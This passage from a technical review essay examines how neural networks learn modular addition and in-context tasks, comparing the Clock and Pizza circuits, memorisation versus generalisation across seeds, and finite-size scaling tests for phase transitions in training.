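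Zhong and colleagues describe the transitions as sharp in their introduction, but later refer to a "continuous phase change". They take the continuous change to suggest that some networks lie between the Clock and the Pizza, perhaps with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They also found a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with standard attention, which faded with further training. Their map could therefore change with the length of training, as the grokking maps could.

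### A Pizza with the outputs of a Clock

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how the ReLU layer of a constant-attention transformer doubles the angle, which is the central step of the Pizza algorithm. They found that each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an approximate integral, and that the rectangles sum to the required wave. Yet when they fitted the network's logits, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%.

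To find out why, they split each ReLU into two parts using the identity ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. For the contribution of the absolute-value part alone, the result reversed, with the Pizza formula explaining 99% and the Clock formula 85%. The network does run the Pizza algorithm, but something else changes its outputs.

Yip and colleagues traced the change to weaker secondary waves in the neurons. In most neurons, the second-strongest frequency is twice the main one. These waves add a term to the logits that is proportional to

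−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the correct logit where the Pizza is weakest. The same doubling appeared in about 84% of neurons across another 150 networks with different seeds.

The secondary waves could change a network's position on the map. Without them, the correct logit on one circle is |cos(d/2)|, where d = w(a − b), and it varies between 0 and 1. If the secondary waves add −0.42 cos d, the logit varies only between about 0.42 and 0.72, and its standard deviation falls by 78%. If the same correction applied to every circle of a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.17, and all other variation stayed the same, the score would rise to about 0.61. This would put the network on the Clock side of the 0.6 cut-off, although its main circuit would still be a Pizza.

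The published Pizza network contains circles that produce a term of the same form. Zhong and colleagues call these circles accompanying pizzas. The circles contribute little to the network's final predictions, and Zhong and colleagues, who used a weight decay of 2, suspect that weight decay pruned them during training. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01. If the suspicion is right, changing the weight decay could move a network across the boundary without changing how it combines the two numbers.

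### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can differ in detail, but argue that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

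According to McCracken and colleagues, each frequency in a network narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way. At frequency 14 in the network of Nanda and colleagues, answers that differ by 8 get almost the same score. The frequency therefore favors a group of answers, such as c, c ± 8, c ± 16 and so on, with scores that fall gradually along the sequence. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Another frequency favors a different group, and adding the scores singles out the answer that the groups share. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

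The evidence starts with individual neurons. They propose that a first-layer neuron receives

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the angles φ and ψ are its phases. They call this a simple neuron. To test the formula, they trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, using ten seeds for each, and replaced the neurons with fitted formulas. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a large part of the grid. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because it shows that the network can do without whatever the formula leaves out. In transformers with several layers, simple neurons were enough for the first layer, but the later layers also needed terms that depend on a + b.

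They also found approximate cosets in both networks published by Zhong and colleagues. When they grouped each network's neurons by frequency, each group favoured a set of near-equivalent answers.

Many different circuits fit the abstract algorithm, but a lookup table does not. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding fit it only loosely, because they learn about p/2 frequencies, far more than log p.

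### The same disc in both networks

Seven months later, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim that constant and standard attention lead to the same representations as well as the same abstract algorithm, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their argument rests on a theorem about the first-layer neurons that share a frequency. It assumes that these neurons are simple, that the two phases of each neuron have the same probability distribution, and that the phases can vary continuously. If each neuron's two phases are equal, the inputs to the whole group depend only on

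(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb).

These points fill a disc and are twice the Pizza's midpoints. If the phases are independent, the inputs to the group keep the positions of a and b on their circles separate, so they form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Clock would place all pairs with the same sum at the same point on a circle, which can't happen under these assumptions.

The theorem rules out the Clock mainly by assuming that neurons are simple. A simple neuron's input is a function of a plus a function of b, and no such sum can equal cos(w(a + b)), which the Clock needs. Refuting the Clock with this theorem therefore requires evidence that real neurons are simple.

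For the published networks, that evidence is strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the inputs of a group of neurons with the same frequency from each network. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc. This result doesn't fit Zhong and colleagues' description of the published Clock, in which attention has already added the angles.

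They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds: transformers with constant attention, transformers with standard attention, networks without attention that added the input vectors, and networks without attention that kept them side by side. For every neuron, they found the input pair (a, b) that activated it most. A simple neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when its two inputs are at the same point on the circle. These pairs were concentrated around a = b in both kinds of transformer and in the networks that added the vectors, but were spread out in the side-by-side networks.

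They compared the patterns using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero if the distributions are identical. It was 0.034 between the two kinds of transformer and at least 0.17 between either kind and the side-by-side networks. The difference between the transformers was small but statistically significant.

A separate test counted the holes in the representations, using 100 seeds for each architecture with one to three layers. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. Both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer, and the side-by-side networks had tori. In all of these networks, the representations became closer to a circle in later layers or in the logits.

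Real networks can fall between the two cases of the theorem. If a neuron's phases differ by an angle δ, a share sin²(δ/2) of the variance in its input lies outside the disc. This share is 1% when δ is about 11 degrees and 50% when δ is 90 degrees. "Disc" therefore means that this share is small, just as "Pizza" means that a network's distance irrelevance is low.

Standard attention also leaves a trace of the multiplication that the Clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some first-layer neurons in these transformers combine a simple term with one that depends on a + b. They describe attention as a source of non-linearity too weak to give all the neurons this form.

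### What happened to the two scores

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both scores, using all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. Networks that added the input vectors were at the Pizza end of both scores, and networks that placed them side by side were at the opposite end. Transformers with standard attention covered a wide range in between and overlapped substantially with constant-attention transformers. Gradient symmetricity separated the two kinds of transformer better than the other score did, but neither separated them reliably. They conclude that the scores detect whether a neuron's two phases differ, rather than which of two algorithms the network uses.

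This interpretation fits the extremes well, but the claim that the two kinds of transformer are very close on every measure is too strong. The discrepancy between them was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves call the second a very strong difference.

A more serious problem is that they group the networks by architecture and treat standard attention as another name for the Clock. Zhong and colleagues had already found a Pizza with standard attention, and the wide range of scores in the new experiment suggests that it contained more of them. If many of the supposed Clocks had Pizza-like scores, we would expect them to resemble the constant-attention networks on average. The experiment shows that the two architectures usually produce similar first layers, but not that a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.17 works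 in the same way as one with 0.85. The best evidence on that question is still the comparison of the two published networks, which includes only one Clock.

### Same or different at which level?

The two published networks are the same or different depending on what we compare.

| Level of comparison | Published Pizza | Published Clock | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Constant | Learned | No |
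| First-layer representation at one frequency | Disc | Disc | Yes |
| Dependence of the correct logit on a − b | Strong | Weak | No |
| Abstract algorithm | Approximate Chinese remainder theorem | Approximate Chinese remainder theorem | Yes |

Part of the dispute is about what "algorithm" means. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by the pattern of its logits rather than by its circuit, because many different circuits that add the two vectors produce the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network. Two networks can therefore use different algorithms in the first sense and the same algorithm in the second. Both usages persist in later work such as *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which presents the Clock and the Pizza as separate algorithms and also cites the work that unifies them.

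There is also a factual disagreement about what the first layer of the published Clock receives, and the evidence favours Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. But the shared disc doesn't explain why removing all but one circle makes only one of the networks fail at particular values of a − b. The networks must differ somewhere between the attention step and the logits, so their mechanisms aren't identical. The difference may be one of degree, such as the strength of the terms that depend on a + b, rather than a choice between two algorithms.

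The right level of comparison depends on what the map is for. Knowing the abstract algorithm is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. Predicting which sums the network will get wrong after losing a circle requires knowing how its logits depend on a − b. Distance irrelevance is useful for that even if "Clock" is the wrong name for networks that score high.

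A more direct test of the scores would be to take only transformers with standard attention, sort them by distance irrelevance, and compare their phases. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the phases should move further apart as the score rises. If the phases stay the same, the score must reflect something later in the network, such as the secondary waves that Yip and colleagues found.

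## Do intermediate values mean mixed networks or a mixture of runs?

Many of the transformers in the Clock and Pizza dispute had scores between the two extremes, and each score described a single network. An intermediate value is harder to interpret when a map shows averages over seeds, as the superposition map of Elhage and colleagues did. Each network may combine two mechanisms, or each may have reached just one outcome, which depends on its seed.

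Suppose an order parameter is 0 for a memorising network and 1 for a generalising one, and a researcher trains ten networks at one setting. Here are three possible results.

| Scores of the ten runs | Mean | Majority label (cut-off 0.5) | Runs above 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.6 | 0.6 | Generalising | 10 | 0 |
| Four at 0, six at 1 | 0.6 | Generalising | 6 | 0.49 |
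| Evenly spaced from 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 | Generalising | 6 | 0.26 |

A heat map would give all three the same colour, whether it showed means or majority labels. Counting the runs above the cut-off doesn't distinguish the two clusters from the even spread. The standard deviation does here, but five runs at 0.34 and five at 0.86 would have the same mean and standard deviation as the even spread. Plotting every run is safest.

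### Testing for two peaks

A large sweep produces too many histograms to inspect by eye, so researchers often use Hartigan's dip test, which dates from 1985. Let F(x) be the fraction of runs that score x or less. If the scores have a single peak, the curve of F gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the distance between the data and the nearest curve of this shape,

Dip = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|,

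where G can be any single-peaked distribution. If every run scores exactly 0 or 1, the dip is half the share of the smaller group. It is 0.2 for the four zeros and six ones in the table, and 0.25, the largest possible value, for an even split.

The researcher judges whether a dip is large by comparing it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution has no clear peak, so it is the single-peaked distribution easiest to mistake for one with two peaks. The sample sizes have to match because chance produces larger dips in smaller samples.

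Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, ran the test on simulated samples of 20 to 50 values. It detected two equal clusters 99% of the time and a 70:30 split 97% of the time. These were easy cases, with the cluster centres 12 and 8 standard deviations apart. Two equal bell-shaped clusters merge into one peak when their centres are less than 2 standard deviations apart, so a single peak doesn't rule out two kinds of run.

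The test can also miss a rare outcome. If 4 of 80 runs score 0 and the other 76 score 1, the dip is only 0.025, which is less than a uniform sample of that size usually gives. With very large samples, a negligible bump is enough for the test to reject a single peak.

Most sweeps have far too few seeds for that. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes a "bimodal" collapse in knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Five seeds of one recipe reached accuracies of 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%, and the paper counts those below 55% as collapsed. A single seed could therefore make the recipe look either respectable or disastrous. But these accuracies are poor evidence of two clusters, because the cut-off falls outside the widest gap, which is between 62.2% and 81.1%.

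### Recalling a task or inferring it

Some of the best evidence on intermediate values comes from sweeps that study in-context learning, in which a transformer learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In these sweeps, researchers can calculate exactly what a memorising network and a generalising network should each output.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems. A task is a list w of eight numbers. Each prompt contains up to 16 examples of an input x and an output y = w·x plus noise, and the transformer must predict each output from the examples before it. The team drew M tasks before training and built every training prompt from one of them, with new inputs and new noise. The control parameter is M, the task diversity.

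A network can solve the training prompts by recall, averaging the M stored tasks with weights that depend on how well each one fits the examples. No method does better on the training tasks. The network can instead use ridge regression, which estimates w from the prompt alone and is the best method for new tasks drawn from the full range.

The two methods differ most on new tasks. Suppose each task is a single slope, the training tasks have slopes 1 and −1, and the prompt contains ten examples with x = 1 and y = 2. With the noise level Raventós and colleagues used, recall predicts y = 1.00 for the next x = 1, because 1 is the stored slope closest to 2. Ridge regression predicts 1.95.

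With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the recalling predictor. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression. When Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per task, the networks became less like ridge regression below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like it above. The researchers inferred that the smooth crossover would become a sharp transition with unlimited prompts per task.

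At 1,024 tasks, a transformer did better than recall on new tasks but worse than ridge regression. Imprecise recall, in which each stored task covers some of the space around it, doesn't explain this intermediate performance. The team replaced every stored task with a cloud of possible tasks and chose the cloud's width to suit new tasks as well as possible, but the transformer still did better than this blurred recall.

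### One network between two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the comparison into an order parameter called relative distance. Let h be the trained network, M the memorising predictor and G the generalising one, and let d measure how much two sets of predictions differ. Then

relative distance = ½ × (1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)).

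The order parameter is 0 if the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. Maps of its value against task diversity and training time covered three tasks: linear regression, labelling, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. Each map had a memorising region and a generalising region, with intermediate values along the boundary.

Those intermediate values belong to individual networks, so a mixture of runs can't explain them. Wurgaft and colleagues could reproduce the networks' predictions as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + exp(−η)), with

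η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. The team estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. With three fitted constants, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the linear regression networks' predictions. The weight changes quickly but smoothly near η = 0, and the team describes the boundary as crossover-like.

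This is strong evidence that one network's outputs can be a blend. But a relative distance of 0.5 isn't enough to identify a blend. Suppose d(G, M) = 1. An even blend is 0.5 away from each predictor, so its relative distance is 0.5. A network that does something else entirely, and is 5 away from both predictors, also has a relative distance of 0.5. Plotting the two absolute distances, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, separates these cases.

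Averages can also be ambiguous within a single network. If d is an average over prompts, a network that answers half the prompts exactly like G and half exactly like M can have the same relative distance as one that blends G and M on every prompt. A histogram over prompts would distinguish these two networks, just as a histogram over seeds distinguishes mixed networks from a mixture of runs.

Relative distance also becomes unreliable when the predictors nearly agree, as they do at high task diversity. If d(G, M) is 0.01, an error of 0.005 in one of the other distances shifts the relative distance by 0.25.

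At high diversity, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks in the urn task kept drifting slowly towards memorisation as training continued, whereas Raventós and colleagues had found that more training made networks above the threshold more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller model four times as long, to two million steps, and its threshold didn't move, but this test could miss a slow enough drift. If the drift is general, the threshold depends on how long the networks train.

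### More than two algorithms

A scale with two ends assumes that a network does one of two things or something in between. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found at least four possibilities in one small task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. Each chain moves at random among ten states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

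A network can predict the next state by counting single states or pairs of neighbouring states. In the sequence ABABAB, single-state counts make A and B equally likely to come next, while pair counts favour A, because A has followed every earlier B. With either kind of count, the network can identify which training chain produced the sequence (retrieval) or estimate the probabilities directly (inference), which gives four possible algorithms.

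Park and colleagues distinguished four algorithms with two tests. They shuffled the prompt, which destroys information about pairs but leaves the single-state counts unchanged. They also gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains. Together, the tests divided the combinations of training time and number of training chains into four phases, and the networks' predictions in each phase resembled those of the corresponding algorithm. A single scale from pair retrieval to pair inference would give a meaningless value for a network that counts single states.

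They also fitted each network's predictions as a weighted average of all four algorithms. With 64 chains, the network moved from single-state inference to pair inference and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly towards pair retrieval. The fit was almost perfect, though that alone isn't very impressive because every network had its own weights. Weights fitted on the training chains also predicted how well the network did on new chains, including when its performance there began to get worse, which is a better test.

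Even so, a network whose outputs equal an average of two algorithms isn't necessarily running both. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) measured attention inside networks trained on the same task: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, whether the second layer matches the current state to its earlier occurrences, and how widely each layer spreads its attention. The four phases reappeared on maps of these measurements.

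They then traced the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average value. In the pair-inference phase, the network uses an induction head, in which the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up which state followed. In the pair-retrieval phase, the second layer instead averages over the whole sequence and produces a vector that identifies the chain. When they took this vector from a chain B sequence and inserted it while the network processed a chain A sequence, the network predicted the next state using chain B's probabilities. This is much better evidence of separate mechanisms than any comparison of outputs, because they changed the proposed cause and observed the predicted effect.

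Gibson and colleagues also found that the averaging circuit can generalise if it has enough training chains and a wide enough vector. When they forced the second layer to attend evenly to all positions, which rules out an induction head, a transformer of suitable width still showed the usual four phases. Relative distance, which is measured from outputs, would therefore give the same score to a generalising network with an induction head and one without.

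### Why seeds disagree near the threshold

Intermediate values can come from blended networks, but also from runs with different seeds that split into two groups. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied such a split in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*. Their network received 100 items from a fixed set of K labelled items, each with its label of +1 or −1, followed by one of the same 100 items without its label. The network could memorise the K labels in its weights or copy the right label from the prompt. Copying also works for items the network has never seen.

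Networks memorised when K was far below 10,000 and copied when it was far above. Close to the threshold, at K = 9,666, the team trained about 250 networks with different seeds. Most of these networks either learned to copy fairly early or still hadn't when training stopped at about 450,000 iterations. Averaging over the runs would give an intermediate value, even though few individual networks were intermediate.

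Nguyen and Reddy ruled out the possibility that their network generalised because it ran out of room to memorise. The part of the network that memorises could store sets of up to 50,000 items, so it still had room at 10,000.

They proposed a race instead. Memorising and copying use largely separate parts of the network, but both reduce the same training loss. As the network memorises, less loss remains, and the copying circuit learns more slowly. If memorisation finishes first, there is almost nothing left to drive copying. The network therefore learns to copy only if

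t < T(K),

where t is the time copying would take without competition and T(K) measures how long memorisation takes. In separate experiments, T(K) grew roughly as K to the power 0.7.

The time t is proportional to n exp(−β₀), where n is the number of items in the prompt and β₀ is the initial strength of the network's attention to matching items. Setting t equal to T(K) gives a threshold proportional to

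(n exp(−β₀))^(1/0.7).

Because β₀ is random, every seed has its own threshold. A seed whose β₀ is lower by 0.1 has a threshold about 15% higher, say 11,500 instead of 10,000. At K = 11,000, the network with the lower threshold copies and the other memorises. The average over many seeds rises gradually with K, even if every network makes an all-or-nothing switch.

The formula also predicts that the threshold grows as the number of items in the prompt raised to the power 1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41, which is close even though the theory describes a much simpler model than the transformer in the experiment.

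In a second task, Gibson and colleagues put the boundary between single-state retrieval and pair inference at about 94 chains. Of 64 seeds trained with 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and others had none after 50,000 iterations. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the boundary. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity raised it tenfold. Both shifts support the race explanation, because a change in speed shouldn't move a boundary that depends only on capacity.

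Capacity does seem to matter at a different boundary. With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the networks first generalised and later began to memorise. The delay before memorisation grew so quickly with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues expect networks with more than about 7,000 chains never to switch, though that figure is an extrapolation.

Gibson and colleagues also plotted the strength of the induction head against the number of chains for 16 seeds. Before combining the curves, they shifted each one sideways so that they all crossed the threshold at the same place. This keeps differences in where the seeds cross from blurring the switch. The combined curve shows how sharply a typical network switches, whereas an average without the shift shows how the chance of generalising depends on the number of chains.

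### Random scaling

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* applies the same idea to model size. In its main synthetic task, transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The team trained 200 seeds at every width and depth. At many sizes, one cluster of networks failed on the longer numbers and another succeeded.

As the networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped, while the mean accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. A researcher who trains one network per size could see either a jump or a smooth curve, depending on whether the next network happens to land in the successful cluster or in the same cluster as the last one. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the initial weights of a small network have no meaningful relation to those of a larger one.

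In the addition task, the cluster of highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, no one-layer network succeeded on the longer sequences, however wide it was. The minimum size for an ability can therefore be well below the size at which most runs acquire it.

Mean accuracy over all runs can fall while mean accuracy among successful runs rises. On the counting task, the mean over all runs fell and then rose again as width increased, but the mean among runs with at least 50% accuracy rose throughout. The overall mean fell because fewer runs succeeded.

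Accuracy can form two clusters even when the networks' average margins have a single peak, so these results need a check with a continuous metric. In modular addition, the margins have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each network. If the average margin varied between seeds in a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 40% of the networks would have accuracy below 10%, another 40% would be above 90%, and only 20% would fall in between.

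For addition, the team replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any symbol in each answer, averaged over the test problems. Two clusters remained, so the pass mark can't be the only cause of the clustering.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training it on a mixture of news text and questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They did this with 80 random resets for each mixture.

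With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most models scored close to 0%. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. At 10%, the models formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or higher. The distribution of exam loss also had more than one peak (dip test, p < 0.001), while the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak, so the split was specific to the exam.

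Some clusters were even visible in the loss but not in the accuracy. Nearly all the models trained with 5% exam questions had an accuracy of about zero, but their losses fell into separate groups.

The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the multiple-choice format. Models in the cluster near 0% scored worse than guessing because they failed to give an answer in that format, so the split doesn't show that one cluster knew the subjects and the other didn't.

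In a grammar experiment from the same paper, intermediate averages reflect both mixed networks and mixtures of runs. Transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb. The test sentences distinguish the rules, so a network that always uses the correct rule scores 100% and one that always uses the simpler rule scores 0%.

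Most three-layer networks scored around 70%, so each of them applied the rules inconsistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer networks had learned the correct rule and the rest the simpler one, a heat map of mean scores would have shown both depths in the same colour.

The dip test confirmed that the distribution of losses had more than one peak in this experiment too. That result alone couldn't have established that the clusters indicate different rules, but here they do, because the experimenters designed the test sentences so that the rules give different answers.

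### Slow runs and failed runs

A limited training budget can split the final scores into two clusters as well as move a boundary. If each network switches abruptly from memorising to generalising, the final scores will be close to 0 or 1 even if the distribution of switching times across networks has a single peak.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how grokking time varies across seeds, using ten configurations with five seeds each and a limit of 150,000 steps. The standard deviation was typically 8% of the mean. It reached 18% for a configuration near the boundary, where chance can decide whether a run groks within the limit.

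Suppose grokking times near a boundary follow a bell curve with a mean of 150,000 steps and a standard deviation of 27,000 steps (18% of the mean). With a training limit of 150,000 steps, half of the runs would grok in time, and a histogram of final accuracy would show two equal clusters. With a limit of 200,000 steps, about 97% would grok. The dip test would correctly detect two peaks in the first histogram, but both would contain the same kind of network at different stages of learning.

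It therefore helps to record when each run switches, as well as its final score, and to continue some of the failed runs. If some of these switch later, at least part of the failed cluster was just slow. Nguyen and Reddy's results look different, since most successful networks switched early and few switched late. Their theory also explains why the others should never switch. Without it, we could only conclude that those networks hadn't switched within the limit of 450,000 iterations.

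*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained its addition networks until they converged on numbers of the training lengths, for at most 30,000 steps. That is a sensible place to stop, but some of the networks in the failed cluster might still have succeeded with more training, as grokking networks do.

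## Does the boundary sharpen as the system grows?

A boundary can survive a continuous metric, many seeds and a longer training budget and still be a crossover. Measurements at a single size can't rule this out. Suppose that the share of runs that end in phase B at a setting x is

1 / (1 + exp(−N(x − c))),

where N is the size of the system and c is the position of the boundary. The share rises from 10% to 90% over a width of 4.39/N, which is 0.44 at N = 10 and 0.044 at N = 100. As N grows without limit, the width shrinks to zero and the change becomes a sharp transition.

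In a second system, the share is 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − c))) at every size. The boundary is always 0.44 wide, so the change is a crossover. At N = 10 the two systems give identical results, so running more seeds at that size would not distinguish them. At N = 100 the first system's boundary is ten times narrower than the second's.

Finite-size scaling compares the boundary's width across system sizes, and it needs a wide range of sizes. If the width were 0.02 + 4.39/N, it would fall from 0.46 at N = 10 to 0.064 at N = 100, almost as fast as in a true transition. Measurements on much larger systems would be needed to show that the width never falls below 0.02.

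In physics, the width at a continuous transition usually shrinks as L^(−1/ν), where L is the length of the system and ν depends on the type of transition. As the control parameter x approaches the critical point c, increasingly distant parts of the system become correlated. *Synchronization transition in the two-dimensional Kuramoto model with dichotomous noise* (2021), a study of coupled oscillators, describes how a finite system's size cuts off these correlations and rounds the singularity. With the right ν, the curves for all sizes coincide when plotted against (x − c)L^(1/ν), which physicists call a data collapse.

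### Susceptibility and the Binder cumulant

Susceptibility measures how strongly the order parameter responds to a small perturbation. In equilibrium it is proportional to system size times the variance of the order parameter, so physicists can estimate it from fluctuations alone. As the system grows, the peak in susceptibility increases without limit at a transition but levels off at a crossover.

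The Binder cumulant compares the fourth and second powers of the order parameter m:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets are averages over many measurements. In a hot magnet, m follows a bell curve around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩² and U = 0. In a cold magnet, m is close to either M or −M, so ⟨m⁴⟩ = ⟨m²⟩² and U = 2/3. At the critical point U approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on size, as *Interplay of quantum and thermal fluctuations in a frustrated magnet* explains, so the curves for different sizes should cross there.

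The crossings can shift with size in small systems, and *Phase boundary near a magnetic percolation transition* (2020) corrects for this shift. If there is no common crossing, the change could be a crossover, according to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026).

A first-order transition looks different because two phases coexist and the order parameter's distribution has two peaks. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* notes that the cumulant then has a pronounced minimum near the transition. To see why, suppose that a fraction w of the measurements are at ±M and the rest are very close to zero. Then U = 1 − 1/(3w), which is 0.33 at w = 0.5 and −2.3 at w = 0.1, so the minimum occurs while the ordered phase is still rare.

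### A sweep over prime numbers

Bi and colleagues applied these tools to their modular addition sweep. The control parameter is the fraction f of the table used for training, and the system size is the modulus p. They used only prime moduli, because a composite modulus would add subgroups that a network could exploit. Every run used the same two-layer transformer of width 128.

Their order parameter is the spectral head–tail contrast. They ran each trained network on held-out pairs, recorded its last hidden vectors and found the directions along which these vectors varied most. If pⱼ is the share of the variance along direction j, the contrast is

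m = log[(p₁ + … + p₅) / (p₆ + … + p₁₂₈)].

m is log 99, or 4.6, when the top five directions hold 99% of the variance, and 0 when they hold half of it. Computing m doesn't require a list of key frequencies, so it avoids the main difficulty with excluded loss.

In the team's first grid of settings, the contrast rose more steeply with f at larger primes. They then repeated the analysis with larger primes and closely spaced fractions around the boundary, again with 50 seeds per setting.

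| | First grid | Denser grid |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Where the cumulant curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of unlimited growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Cumulant minimum, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

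The crossings showed no significant drift with size in either grid. The team fitted two curves to the height of the susceptibility peak at each prime p, a power of p, which grows without limit, and a constant times 1 − exp(−bp), which levels off. They compared the fits with AIC, a score that penalises error and extra parameters, but both curves have two parameters, so only the error matters. With one peak per prime, the AIC differences mean that the levelling curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law in the first grid and 16 times in the second.

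Bi and colleagues leave the order of the transition unresolved because the evidence conflicts. The cumulant became negative at the two largest primes, as it would at a first-order transition, but the distribution of the contrast across seeds had only one peak in every near-critical setting. They also decline to give critical exponents, because estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared. Between p = 53 and p = 397, a value of 0.5 would narrow the boundary by a factor of 2.7, and a value of 3.0 would narrow it by a factor of about 420.

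This test is better than those applied to most claims about phase transitions in networks. The team says that drifting crossings, a susceptibility that levels off, or a lack of steepening would have counted against a transition.

### What else changes with p?

Bi and colleagues concede that a very large p would strain a transformer of fixed width, but their primes may already be large enough for this to matter. A layer of width 128 has at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, enough to give each of 53 symbols its own but not each of 149. Nine of the 13 primes in the first grid are below 128, while all six in the denser grid are above it. The higher crossing and the negative minima in the second grid could therefore reflect a shortage of width instead of an approach to the infinite limit. This objection and the others below without a named source are inferences from the design, not published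 criticisms.

The number of passes through the training data also varies with p. Every run had at most 40,000 steps with batches of 512 examples, which at f = 0.4 amounts to about 18,000 passes at p = 53 but only 325 at p = 397. If networks near the boundary are the slowest to generalise, some of those at large p may have reached the step limit before they could do so.

The crossings also depend on choices in the analysis. Thirteen primes form 78 pairs, and a pair of noisy curves can cross more than once. The team kept only the crossings on the "dominant branch", which gave 0.390 for the first grid, whereas their original analysis of addition gave 0.411. The spread narrowed to 0.019 in the denser grid, but that grid covers only fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. Crossings scattered evenly over this range would have a standard deviation of 0.029, so the reported spread, if it is also a standard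 deviation, is not much tighter than chance.

The boundary for multiplication, 0.431 in the original analysis, suggests how large the error might be. Apart from pairs that contain zero, multiplication modulo a prime p is addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed, and renaming should make no difference to a network with random initial embeddings. The boundaries for multiplication and addition should therefore be close. The gap of 0.020 between them could come from subgroups, since p − 1 is composite for these primes, or from measurement error.

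The AIC comparison rejects only one kind of crossover, described by the curve 1 − exp(−bp), which grows at most in proportion to p. A peak that grew as p² up to p = 1,000 and then levelled off would also indicate a crossover, but a power law would fit it better than this curve at every prime in the sweep. Bi and colleagues accept that they tested only a simple alternative.

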